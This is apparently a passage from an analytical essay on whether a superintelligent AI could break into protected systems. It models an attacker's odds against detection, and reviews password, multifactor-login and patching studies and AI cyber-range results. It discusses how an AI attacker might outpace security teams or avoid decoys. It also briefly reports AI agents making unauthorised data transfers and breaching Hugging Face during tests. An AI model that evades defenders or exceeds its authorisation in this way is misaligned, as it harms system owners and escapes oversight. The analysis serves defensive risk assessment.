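An attacker can search for a gap offline, by studying a copy of the target on its own machines, or live, by trying things on the target itself. A burglar who spends a month practising at home on the same make of lock takes less risk than one who spends a month trying keys in the victim's front door.

The same difference matters for passwords. A website can lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but someone who steals the site's file of hashed (scrambled) passwords can test guesses offline, as fast as their own computer will run. *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, 2014) estimates that a password is probably safe from guessing on the live site if it would survive about a million guesses, and from offline guessing only if it would survive about 10¹⁴, a hundred million times as many. The paper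 also finds that offline attacks are possible in far fewer situations than people generally believe. The thief has to get the file first, and doesn't need to guess if the site stored its passwords unscrambled.

Software is usually easy to search offline for flaws, since anyone can download an open-source program or buy a commercial one. A particular company's network is harder to search this way, because an outsider doesn't normally have a copy of its settings and passwords or know what mistakes its administrators have made recently.

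Most other routes are even harder to test. An AI could rehearse a conversation with a simulated official, or test a pathogen on a simulated lung, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation. To find out whether the plan worked, it would eventually have to talk to the official or get somebody to do laboratory work, and either might attract attention.

### A model of the search

Suppose each live probe finds a usable gap with probability q. If it finds nothing, the defenders notice it with probability d and end the attempt. If they don't notice, the attacker is back where it started and can try again. Its overall chance of winning, W, is therefore

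W = q + (1 − q)(1 − d)W

and solving for W gives

W = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

If q and d are both 0.001, the attacker wins 50 percent of the time. It would need a thousand probes on average to find a gap, but the defenders would catch it about as quickly. Making gaps ten times rarer or detection ten times more likely lowers the attacker's chance of winning to about 9 percent.

| Chance that a probe finds a gap (q) | Chance that defenders catch a failed probe (d) | Attacker's chance of winning (W) |
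|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% |

Every row of the table has a gap, so the second premise holds in all five, but the attacker usually loses in three of them.

The model also works for persuasion. In the earlier example, an AI could persuade each official with probability 0.3, and half of those who refused reported it. If it needed only one official and could keep approaching new ones until one reported it, it would succeed 46 percent of the time.

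When q and d are small, W depends almost entirely on their ratio. An attacker that makes ten times as many probes an hour finishes sooner, but it is no more likely to win if each probe is as noticeable as before. Speed does help if the defenders' chance of noticing depends on elapsed time, for example if somebody reads the logs once a day. Probing ten times as fast then cuts the risk per probe to roughly a tenth.

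The formula understates the attacker's chance of success because it assumes that the defenders end the attempt as soon as they notice it. Suppose q is 0.001 and d is 0.01, but the attacker manages another thousand probes after the alarm before somebody cuts it off. Its chance rises from 9 to 67 percent. It also does better if it can start again after being caught, as criminals often can by changing their address or their victim. Ten separate attempts at 9 percent each give it a 61 percent chance of at least one success, though a superintelligence might not get that many attempts.

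Offline, d is zero, so an attacker that can keep trying will eventually find any gap its search can reach. If each try costs c, the average cost of finding a gap is c/q. At $20 a try and one success in a thousand, that comes to $20,000. The attacker may still run out of time, since the defenders may find the gap themselves or replace the system. With time for only 200 such tries, it has an 18 percent chance of finding the gap.

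The attacker then has to use what it found on the real target, where the defenders might notice. If a rehearsed attack works 90 percent of the time, the defenders catch half of the failures, and the attacker can retry after the rest, it eventually succeeds about 95 percent of the time. A good offline search can therefore make live detection nearly irrelevant, unless the copy differs from the real target in a way that affects the attack.

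### Why most internet users go unharmed

Most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, even though almost everybody does something careless. If attackers always found the weakest link, most of these users would presumably have lost money by now. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why they haven't by looking at the attacker's costs. Someone who attacks millions of people at once has to make a profit across all of them, including those on whom the attack fails.

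Their example is a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each name costs $1 to discover, one person in a thousand uses it as a bank password, and each of those accounts yields $200. The attacker spends $1,000,000 and steals $200,000. A thousand of the people would be profitable to attack, but the attacker can't tell which ones without paying to find out every dog's name.

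To break even, the attack needs one person in 200 to use their dog's name as a password. If fewer do, the attack loses money, and the careless few are safe because the rest chose better passwords. Florêncio and Herley call this a "sum-of-effort" defense, because a group's safety against a mass attacker depends on the combined effort of all its members, whereas against a weakest-link attacker the group is only as safe as its most careless member. The underlying assumption, according to notes on rud.is from their 2011 talk, is that attackers attack only when they expect to gain more than they lose.

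Giving each victim individual attention is expensive too. *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of slides on an earlier paper by Herley, describes a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Assuming the campaign broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach only 386 people for the same money. Personalizing the emails might have raised the yield by a factor of 4.5, but would have been worthwhile only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost of each email.

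A superintelligence trying to take over might not be like this. It could need just one laboratory or one minister, and learning the name of one minister's dog costs $1. It also wouldn't have to make a profit, and it might be willing to spend almost any amount.

The result does apply to plans that need many targets. If an AI had to disable most of a country's power companies, one careless company would not be enough, so the effort of the others would matter. But Microsoft's outage showed that many organizations can amount to one target if they share a supplier.

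### What AI finds offline, and for how much

Carlini and colleagues put each program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and essentially asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to test them. To stop hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the team gave each copy a different file, starting with those the model had rated most promising. Another copy then assessed whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

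A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but as the team points out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds a flaw that serious, the expected cost of finding one is c/q, which is close to the whole $20,000. The same search produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost at most a few hundred dollars or so.

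A search for flaws in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. One of the flaws it found was 16 years old. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 contains a real slice numbered 65,535, which makes the program write data where it shouldn't. Researchers had tested FFmpeg for years with millions of random videos, but a random video is very unlikely to have that many slices in a frame.

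An attacker who finds a flaw may still be unable to use it. The OpenBSD flaw only crashes machines, and the team thinks the one in FFmpeg would be hard to turn into a working attack. In a separate test, Mythos Preview got five attempts at each of a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, 250 in all. It produced a working attack in 181 of them, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes, however, that each attempt began from a crash somebody had already found, that the testers had removed Firefox's other protections, and that nobody outside Anthropic had repeated the test. It also reports that Anthropic turned a known flaw in Linux into full control of a machine in less than a day, for under $2,000.

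These sums are small for a criminal gang, let alone a superintelligence, and they are probably falling. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the next models substantially exceeded that trend.

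Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, developers had fully patched less than 1 percent of the potential flaws. Part of the delay was deliberate, because the team had professionals check each serious report before sending it, to spare volunteer developers from false alarms. The checkers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 cases. But they couldn't keep up, and by September most of the flaws were still unchecked, according to a Help Net Security headline. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. An attacker who ran the same search could start using the results the same day.

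### What AI has done on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. As with a live target, the model has to explore a network it hasn't seen before. But in most of these tests, nobody is there to remove the model from the network, so d is effectively zero.

One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 out of 10 attempts.

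AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It has separate sections for office work, administration and research, a dedicated computer for administrators, and encrypted or signed internal traffic. The model starts with a connection but no password, and has to obtain the scrambled password of the research section's administrator. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, as they had in The Last Ones. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

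On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed.

| Range | Model | Successes | Typical cost or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
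| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 and 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 and 15.4 hours |

This is strong evidence that a well-designed network can contain gaps its designers don't know about, and that a current AI can find them cheaply. The models even used a gap that nobody had meant to include, a misconfigured router that let them reach protected internal machines without first breaking in from outside. AISI will fix the router settings in the next version.

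Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than reality. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The software lacked the latest patches. An automated program monitored each computer for malicious activity, but there was no security team to respond.

The missing security team matters most for the third premise. The tests measured c/q, the cost of finding a gap, but barely accounted for d. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* also reports him saying that such attacks are detectable, but warning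 that this helps only if the defenders react in time.

A faster attacker can beat a security team without being any stealthier. If, for illustration, the team had a 10 percent chance each hour of spotting the intruder and throwing it out, GPT-6 Astra, at its median time of 42.6 hours, would have a 1 percent chance of finishing first. GPT-6.2 Astra, at 15.4 hours, would have a 20 percent chance, and its fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would have a 57 percent chance. The calculation assumes that the team can see everything the model does, but the model could do some of the work out of sight on its own machine.

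There is less evidence from defended networks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how the consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models against a defended network and scored them on what the network's logs showed they had done. Only Claude Mythos got to the end of the test.

People have caught some AI agents misbehaving outside the laboratory. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that on 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems and traced them to AI agents doing things the testers hadn't authorised. That month, OpenAI's agents also broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Neither case gives a value for d, because nobody can count the agents that went unnoticed.

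The prices in the Zero Energy tests also suggest that Florêncio and Herley's result still protects targets that are worth very little to an attacker. At $168, an attack would be worthwhile against almost any company with secrets to sell. But the spammer in Roitzsch's example still couldn't afford to use GPT-6.2 Astra, because its runs cost about $2.30 per million tokens and $0.00002 would buy only about nine tokens. A smaller, cheaper model might change that.

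### Raising the risk of each probe

Defenders can increase d with decoys, called honeypots. A decoy is a fake server, account or document that honest users have no reason to touch, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Suppose q and d are both 0.001, and the defenders then make one machine in ten a convincing decoy. About a tenth of the attacker's probes now set off an alarm, and its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

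A superintelligence would presumably be good at recognising decoys. If it could identify and avoid nine out of ten, its chance of success would be about 8 percent. That is still far below the 50 percent it would have without decoys, and the decoys may cost little, but they help only if somebody responds to the alarm. They also do nothing against an attacker that studies downloaded software on its own computers.

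Defenders can also keep changing passwords, network addresses and the arrangement of machines, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. Against a search for a single gap, this helps only modestly. Suppose there is one gap in a thousand possible places and d is 0.001. An attacker who can rule out each place after checking it has a 63 percent chance of finding the gap before the defenders catch it. If the gap keeps moving at random, the attacker can no longer rule places out, but its chance falls only to 50 percent. Changes should do more against an attack with many steps, since the attacker may have to repeat the early ones and risk discovery each time.

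Modern operating systems already do something like this by shuffling where they keep things in memory each time the machine starts. An attacker who guesses wrong usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. But the shuffling protects the system only while the new arrangement stays secret. A second flaw can reveal it, and Mythos Preview's attacks on Linux and other systems included ways around the shuffling.

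### Who looks first

If AI makes it easy for everyone to search for gaps, the advantage may go to whoever looks first, which could easily be the attacker. An attacker can use a gap immediately, while defenders have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks will probably grow (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

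However, a company can search its own program for gaps before releasing it, when outside attackers have no copy to study. It has the full source code and runs no risk of being thrown out of the system. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run for this reason, though they think attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. They compare AI to fuzzers, which test programs by feeding them random input. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defense.

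Defenders have started using AI models to look for gaps in their own systems. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software, and says that together they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, then fixed several real ones.

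But an attacker may find a gap even if the defenders miss very little. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws and the defenders find and fix each with probability 0.9. An attacker whose search is just as good, but independent of theirs, has a 61 percent chance of finding at least one flaw they missed. A superintelligence that could find every flaw would have only a slightly better chance, 65 percent, because in the other 35 percent of cases the defenders would have fixed all ten. If the attacker used the same AI in the same way as the defenders, it would find mostly flaws they had already fixed, and its chance could be close to zero. The common cause, in this case the shared AI, helps the defenders here, but it would not help them against an attacker that could find kinds of flaw their own AI never noticed.

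Old software is a bigger problem, because attackers already have it. A patch can help them, since they can compare the new version with the old one to see what changed. If an AI can build an attack from that in less than a day, as Anthropic's did with Linux, anyone who takes a week to install the patch is vulnerable for most of that week. Haigh advises organizations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours. He also cites AISI's estimate that freely downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones. Defenders with early access to the best models therefore have roughly that long to search for gaps first.

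By September 2026, according to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates for several months, with no comparable rise in attacks. But in November the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC as saying that the attacks mostly exploited old weaknesses, and that the change was in their speed, persistence and low cost. Searching for flaws before attackers did would not have helped victims who hadn't installed an available patch.

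The reply is also mostly about software. A company can examine a program before release and patch it afterwards. Nobody can do the same for the human immune system, so defenders who found a dangerous pathogen before the attacker did would have a head start on a vaccine but no quick fix.

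## Checking whether closing the most used routes has reduced break-ins

If the strong conclusion of the weakest-link argument is right, closing the routes that attackers use most should leave the number of break-ins unchanged, because attackers will switch to other routes. Computer security is a good place to check this because most networks have many ways in, defenders have closed some but never all of them, and several companies count the break-ins.

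A fair test has to count break-ins by every route. If a bank bricks up its back door, burglaries through that door will stop even if the burglars have started using the windows. Many security statistics count only break-ins by the route that was closed.

### How concentrated attacks are

Attackers use a small share of the openings available to them. Allodi's *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* analysed 75.7 million attacks that the security company Symantec recorded between July 2009 and December 2012. The attacks exploited 374 software vulnerabilities, but most attacks used only a few of these. In office software, 5 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities (about seven out of 146) drew 94 percent of the attacks.

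| Type of software | Exploited vulnerabilities | Attacks on the top 5% | Attacks on the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs | 146 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Windows | 87 | 91.3% | 96.5% |
| Browsers | 55 | 68.2% | 91.3% |
| Plug-ins such as Flash | 86 | 24% | 31% |

Plug-ins are the exception, possibly because people rarely updated software that ran in the background, which would have kept old flaws useful for longer.

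Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* covers 237,687 published vulnerabilities. Only about 6 percent have ever shown signs of exploitation, and fewer than one in twenty of those reached more than a tenth of organizations. Newer flaws have had less time to attract attackers. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, found that attackers had used only 1 percent of the vulnerabilities numbered in 2025 by the end of that year. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period. The percentage has fallen from a peak of 2.7 percent in late 2023 because researchers are publishing so many more flaws. Compared with the previous six months, the number published rose by 45 percent and the number newly exploited rose by 10 percent.

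These counts miss attacks that nobody noticed. Symantec's data came mostly from home users, and Allodi warns that the results apply only to untargeted attacks. An intruder who used an unknown flaw once, against one ministry, might not appear in any of these figures.

The concentration of attacks on a few flaws is also weaker evidence against the strong conclusion than it looks. Closing the seven most attacked flaws in office software would have cut attacks by 94 percent if the attackers who relied on them had given up, but not at all if they had all switched to the other 139 flaws. Allodi's explanation is consistent with switching. He proposes a "Law of the Work-Averse Attacker", under which an attacker who already has an exploit that works on enough machines has no reason to acquire another. If he is right, many of the unused flaws are ones attackers could switch to if their current exploits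 stopped working.

Replacing a closed route still seems to take attackers time and money. For *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018), Allodi infiltrated a Russian criminal market and found that the typical gap between new exploits for a given company's software was six months. Exploits that were twice as expensive had roughly half the odds of being seen in large-scale attacks. These findings come from one market, and the link between price and attacks is a correlation.

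### How intruders get in

The two best-known annual surveys of break-ins count them by the intruder's first step. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from almost a hundred contributors. Mandiant, Google's security company, uses only its own investigations from 2025. The Mandiant figures below come from Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, except the stolen-password figure, which comes from SecurityWeek.

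| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 11% by voice, 6% by email |
| Using a stolen password | 13% | 9% |
| Winning trust with an invented story | 6% | Not listed separately |
| Using an earlier break-in, often by another group | Not listed separately | 10% |

Break-ins are much less concentrated on a few routes into an organization than attacks are on a few software flaws. About two thirds of these break-ins started in some way other than through a software flaw, or in a way that nobody identified, so fixing every flaw might not have prevented them.

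These shares can't show whether closing a route reduced the total number of break-ins. In Verizon's data, software flaws rose from 20 to 31 percent of break-ins in a year and replaced stolen passwords as the leading first step. Better login security could have caused this, but so could a surge in attacks on software while password thefts stayed level. Security Point Break (2026) points out that some of the fall in password abuse comes from Verizon now separately counting break-ins that used invented stories. Testing the strong conclusion requires comparing similar targets with and without a defense.

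### Adding a second proof of identity

Multifactor authentication requires something besides a password, usually a code or a tap on the user's phone. It closes one of the most used routes, because a thief with only the password can no longer log in.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer, from April to September 2022. Specialists examined a sample of accounts with suspicious activity and found 1,525 compromised accounts with multifactor login and 15,195 without it. The team then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of all compromised accounts the specialists had found, and divided the counts by that fraction. For accounts with multifactor login, the fraction was about 2.6 percent, which gives roughly 59,000 compromised accounts.

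| | Estimated compromised accounts | Share of all accounts in the group |
|---|---|---|
| With multifactor login | 59,414 | 0.0079% |
| Without multifactor login | 7,085,925 | 1.0071% |

The reduction in risk is 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.2 percent. Sampling error makes little difference, since the least favourable ends of the published ranges still give a reduction of about 98.9 percent.

The comparison counts compromised accounts however the intruder got in, so it would have included accounts whose attackers switched to another way into the same account. If the strong conclusion were true of these accounts, the two groups should have had similar rates of compromise.

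The groups weren't randomly assigned, however. Careful firms probably adopt multifactor login first, and they may also train their staff better and patch sooner. To explain the whole difference, those other habits would have to make their accounts about 127 times safer. If the habits made them ten times safer, which seems high, multifactor login would still have cut the remaining risk by 92 percent.

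Undetected break-ins are harder to allow for. The specialists looked only at accounts that had shown suspicious activity, and an intruder skilled enough to get past multifactor login may also be better at looking like the real user. The study would then miss a larger share of the break-ins among protected accounts. Microsoft sells the product, and its own staff decided which accounts counted as compromised.

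A second part of the study deals better with the problem of careful firms. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had multifactor login and that attackers had tried to enter with the stolen password. That password alone would have let them into an ordinary account. Multifactor login stopped 98.6 percent of the attacks. It failed 1.66 percent of the time when the code came by text message and about 1 percent of the time with Microsoft's phone app.

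An intruder may need only one account to get inside an organization, so protecting most accounts may not protect the organization. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts that face Microsoft's average risks independently. With no multifactor login, at least one account is almost certain to be compromised within the five months. The chance falls to 66 percent if 900 of the accounts have multifactor login, and to 8 percent if all 1,000 do.

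Covering the first nine tenths of the accounts therefore lowered the company's risk by about 34 percentage points, and covering the last tenth lowered it by another 58. The earlier example of five independent routes followed the same pattern, with each closure lowering the risk more than the one before. This pattern is also why the weakest-link saying appeals to people who run networks. A company with 10,000 accounts would have a 55 percent chance of losing at least one account even with complete coverage, so it would need further defenses inside the network.

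### From bots to hired hackers

Google's data show how much the result depends on the attacker. When a login looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new country, Google asks for more proof of identity. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) took logins from early 2018 that they could attribute to hijackers and checked how often the hijackers failed these challenges. The hijackers were bots that automatically tried stolen passwords on huge numbers of accounts, phishers who tricked people into giving up passwords in bulk, and targeted attackers who went after particular people.

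| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place of the last login | 100% | 10% | – |
| Give the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Approve a prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Use a security key | 100% | 100% | Both of two attacks |

There were 300,000 challenges to bots and 50,867 to phishers, but only 453 to targeted attackers, on 214 accounts. For targeted attackers, the margin of error is 6 percentage points for text messages, 9 for phone prompts and 20 for phone numbers.

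In almost every row, the defense gets weaker as the attacker takes more trouble. A bot can't read somebody's text messages, but a phisher can set up a fake login page that asks for the code and passes it on to Google before it expires. Doerfler and colleagues think targeted attackers did better because they had more sophisticated tools and more time for each victim. A phone prompt may be safer than a text because it shows where the login is coming from, so the victim can notice if it's the wrong country.

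Other evidence comes from hackers who break into accounts for a fee. In *New research*, a Google blog post about the study, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) put the price at about $750 per account. If the first message fails, these hackers may keep trying for more than a month. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that only about one user in a million faces this level of risk.

Persistence matters because the percentages in the table are for single challenges, and attackers faced an average of about two per targeted account. If a text message code stops 76 percent of attempts, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries twice gets through at least once 42 percent of the time. Unsuccessful attackers in the study faced as many as twelve challenges before giving up.

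The study had no control group without challenges, and Google was measuring its own product. Google had already identified all the targeted accounts as victims, so the best attackers may be missing. The figures for bots could be too favourable, since some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked. These problems give little reason to doubt the direction of the gradient, because missing the best attackers and including bots that only checked passwords would tend to make it look steeper at one end and shallower at the other.

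### Ways around multifactor login

Both studies are several years old, and attackers have adapted. Kutscher reports that criminal groups now telephone company help desks and talk staff into letting them past multifactor login. They also steal session cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. An intruder who copies one doesn't need the password or the code. Google Cloud (2026) reports that voice phishing was the most common first step in break-ins to cloud services, at 23 percent.

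These figures show that multifactor login can fail, but not how often, because they count only successful intrusions. As a defense spreads, a growing share of victims will have it even if it works as well as ever. Suppose multifactor login cuts an account's risk by 99 percent. Accounts that have it would make up about 8 percent of compromised accounts when 90 percent of all accounts use it, and about half when 99 percent do. A manager who heard that half of all victims had multifactor login might wrongly conclude that it had stopped working.

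To find out whether protection has declined, someone would have to repeat Microsoft's comparison for current attackers, preferably also counting break-ins through help desks and stolen cookies.

### Patching deadlines and security certificates

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, so that the most used routes are closed first. Civilian federal agencies have to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines, and many private companies use the catalog as a guide.

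Compliance outside government is poor. According to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop, more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the catalog's flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the typical organization had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records and sells vulnerability management software.

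Patching deadlines can't prevent every attack, even if everyone meets them. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had exploited 29 percent of 2025's newly exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws were published, up from 24 percent in 2024. The figure fell to 23 percent in the first half of 2026. No deadline could have prevented those first attacks, though it could still protect everyone the attackers hadn't reached yet. But Cyentia reports that 38 percent of exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities more than ten years old, and patching should be far more effective against these.

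None of these figures separates break-ins at organizations that met the deadlines from break-ins at similar ones that didn't, so we can't tell from them how many break-ins the catalog prevented. The rise in attacks through software flaws doesn't show that the catalog failed either, since most organizations left most of the listed flaws at least partly open. A better test would compare federal agencies with similar organizations not covered by the rule, before and after it took effect, and count break-ins of every kind.

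Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme comes closer to testing the effect of closing several common routes at once. To earn a certificate, an organization needs firewalls, secure settings, up-to-date software, controls on who can log in, and protection against malicious programs. The British government says that organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Claims are a useful measure because they can follow from a break-in by any route, though a firm that doesn't know its secrets were stolen won't make one. But organizations choose whether to apply, and those that get a certificate are likely to be careful in other ways too. If this extra care alone made them four times less likely to claim, the controls would account for a reduction of 68 percent.

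The evidence that closing common routes reduces break-ins by ordinary criminals is therefore strong for multifactor login, suggestive for certification and incomplete for patching deadlines. The strong conclusion looks false for these attackers. It requires them to make up nearly all their losses by switching to other routes, and Microsoft's comparison shows that they didn't on the accounts it covered. They may have moved to other accounts or companies, which a comparison between accounts can't detect.

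### Extending the gradient to a superintelligence

These results are weak evidence that the same defenses would stop a superintelligence, because the defenses failed more often against more capable attackers. Text message codes failed against 0 percent of bots, 4 percent of phishers and 24 percent of hired hackers. Phone prompts failed against 0, 1 and 10 percent. If each failure rate rose from hired hackers to a superintelligence by the same factor as it did from phishers to hired hackers, both defenses would fail every time.

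But much of the difference between these three kinds of attacker is in how much effort they spend on each victim, so they don't form a scale of intelligence. A hired hacker who is paid $750 to work on one account for a month isn't necessarily cleverer than a phisher. The data don't show what would happen if an attacker became ten times more intelligent and spent the same effort.

A defense that works well today could become less effective without any attacker being superhuman, if attackers can put more effort into each victim. An AI of roughly human ability could research each victim, write convincing messages and follow up for weeks, for far less than $750. Attacks that only one user in a million faces today might then become routine. If all phishers became as successful as targeted attackers, they would get past text message codes six times as often for the same number of attempts.

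The data for 2025 showed little sign of this. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Verizon found that attackers used AI mostly for familiar techniques, and that less than 2.5 percent of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon ones. According to Garrity, attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery by the middle of 2026, about the same proportion as for vulnerabilities in general. Most of this evidence predates the models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, so it is weak evidence of what attackers with such models would do.

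The gradient also varies with what the defense relies on. Asking users where they last logged in stops bots but hardly any phishers, because the victim can tell the phisher the answer. A security key is a small device that checks the website's address before it responds, so even a user who is fooled by a fake page can't give the attacker a usable response. Thomas and Moscicki report that no user who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation. An attacker who is better at deception should have little more success against that check, but could have much more success against a help desk employee who can issue a replacement key.

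The sample includes only two targeted attacks on security keys, both of which failed. Even if such attacks succeeded 30 percent of the time, there would be a 49 percent chance of both failing. How the keys work is a better reason to trust them, and it would also apply to a more capable attacker, as long as that attacker could not break the cryptography or compromise the device.

Even a strong defense may not stop a superintelligence that needs only one account in a particular ministry. If phone prompts blocked 90 percent of its attempts and it tried once on each of 50 suitable employees, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of getting into at least one account. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody raises the alarm after the first few failures.

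## Checking where attackers go when a route is closed

Microsoft's comparison showed that intruders got into far fewer of the accounts with multifactor login, but not whether they then gave up or went after someone else. Displacement occurs when a blocked attacker switches to another route, target or time. A defense can also protect targets it doesn't cover. If a car park puts up cameras, thieves may also avoid the unguarded one next door because they don't know how far the cameras can see. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

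Measuring what a defense achieved overall requires a subtraction:

net benefit = harm prevented on the closed route − harm added elsewhere

Suppose new locks prevent 100 burglaries on a housing estate, but the surrounding streets have 30 more than they would otherwise have had. The net benefit is 70 fewer burglaries, and displacement is 30 percent. If the surrounding streets have 10 fewer burglaries instead, the net benefit is 110 fewer. The strong conclusion of the weakest-link argument requires displacement of 100 percent.

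### Metal detectors and kidnappings

In 1973, US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, Landes (1978) used the pattern of hijackings up to 1972 to estimate that, without the screening, there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings between 1973 and 1976 on top of the 11 that took place. To find the net number of attacks prevented, we would also have to subtract any increase in other kinds of attack that the screening caused, which he didn't count.

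Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tried to supply the second half. They took the number of attacks of each type by transnational terrorists in every quarter from 1968 to 1988 and analysed them with a vector autoregression. This method predicts the number of attacks of each type from the numbers of every type in earlier quarters. They combined it with intervention analysis, which adds a variable that switches on when a policy starts. In a simplified version that looks back only one quarter, the equation for attacks of type k is

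yₖ(t) = aₖ + Σⱼ bₖⱼ yⱼ(t − 1) + cₖM(t) + error

Here yₖ(t) is the number of attacks of type k in quarter t, and aₖ is a constant. The b terms measure how much last quarter's attacks of each type carry over into this quarter. M(t) is 0 before the metal detectors were installed and 1 afterwards, so cₖ is their immediate effect on attacks of type k. If c is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, terrorists may have switched from hijacking to kidnapping.

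The eventual effect can be larger than the immediate one. Suppose c is −4 for hijackings and a fifth of any change carries over to the next quarter. If other types of attack don't affect hijackings, the fall grows to 4 / (1 − 0.2) = 5 hijackings a quarter.

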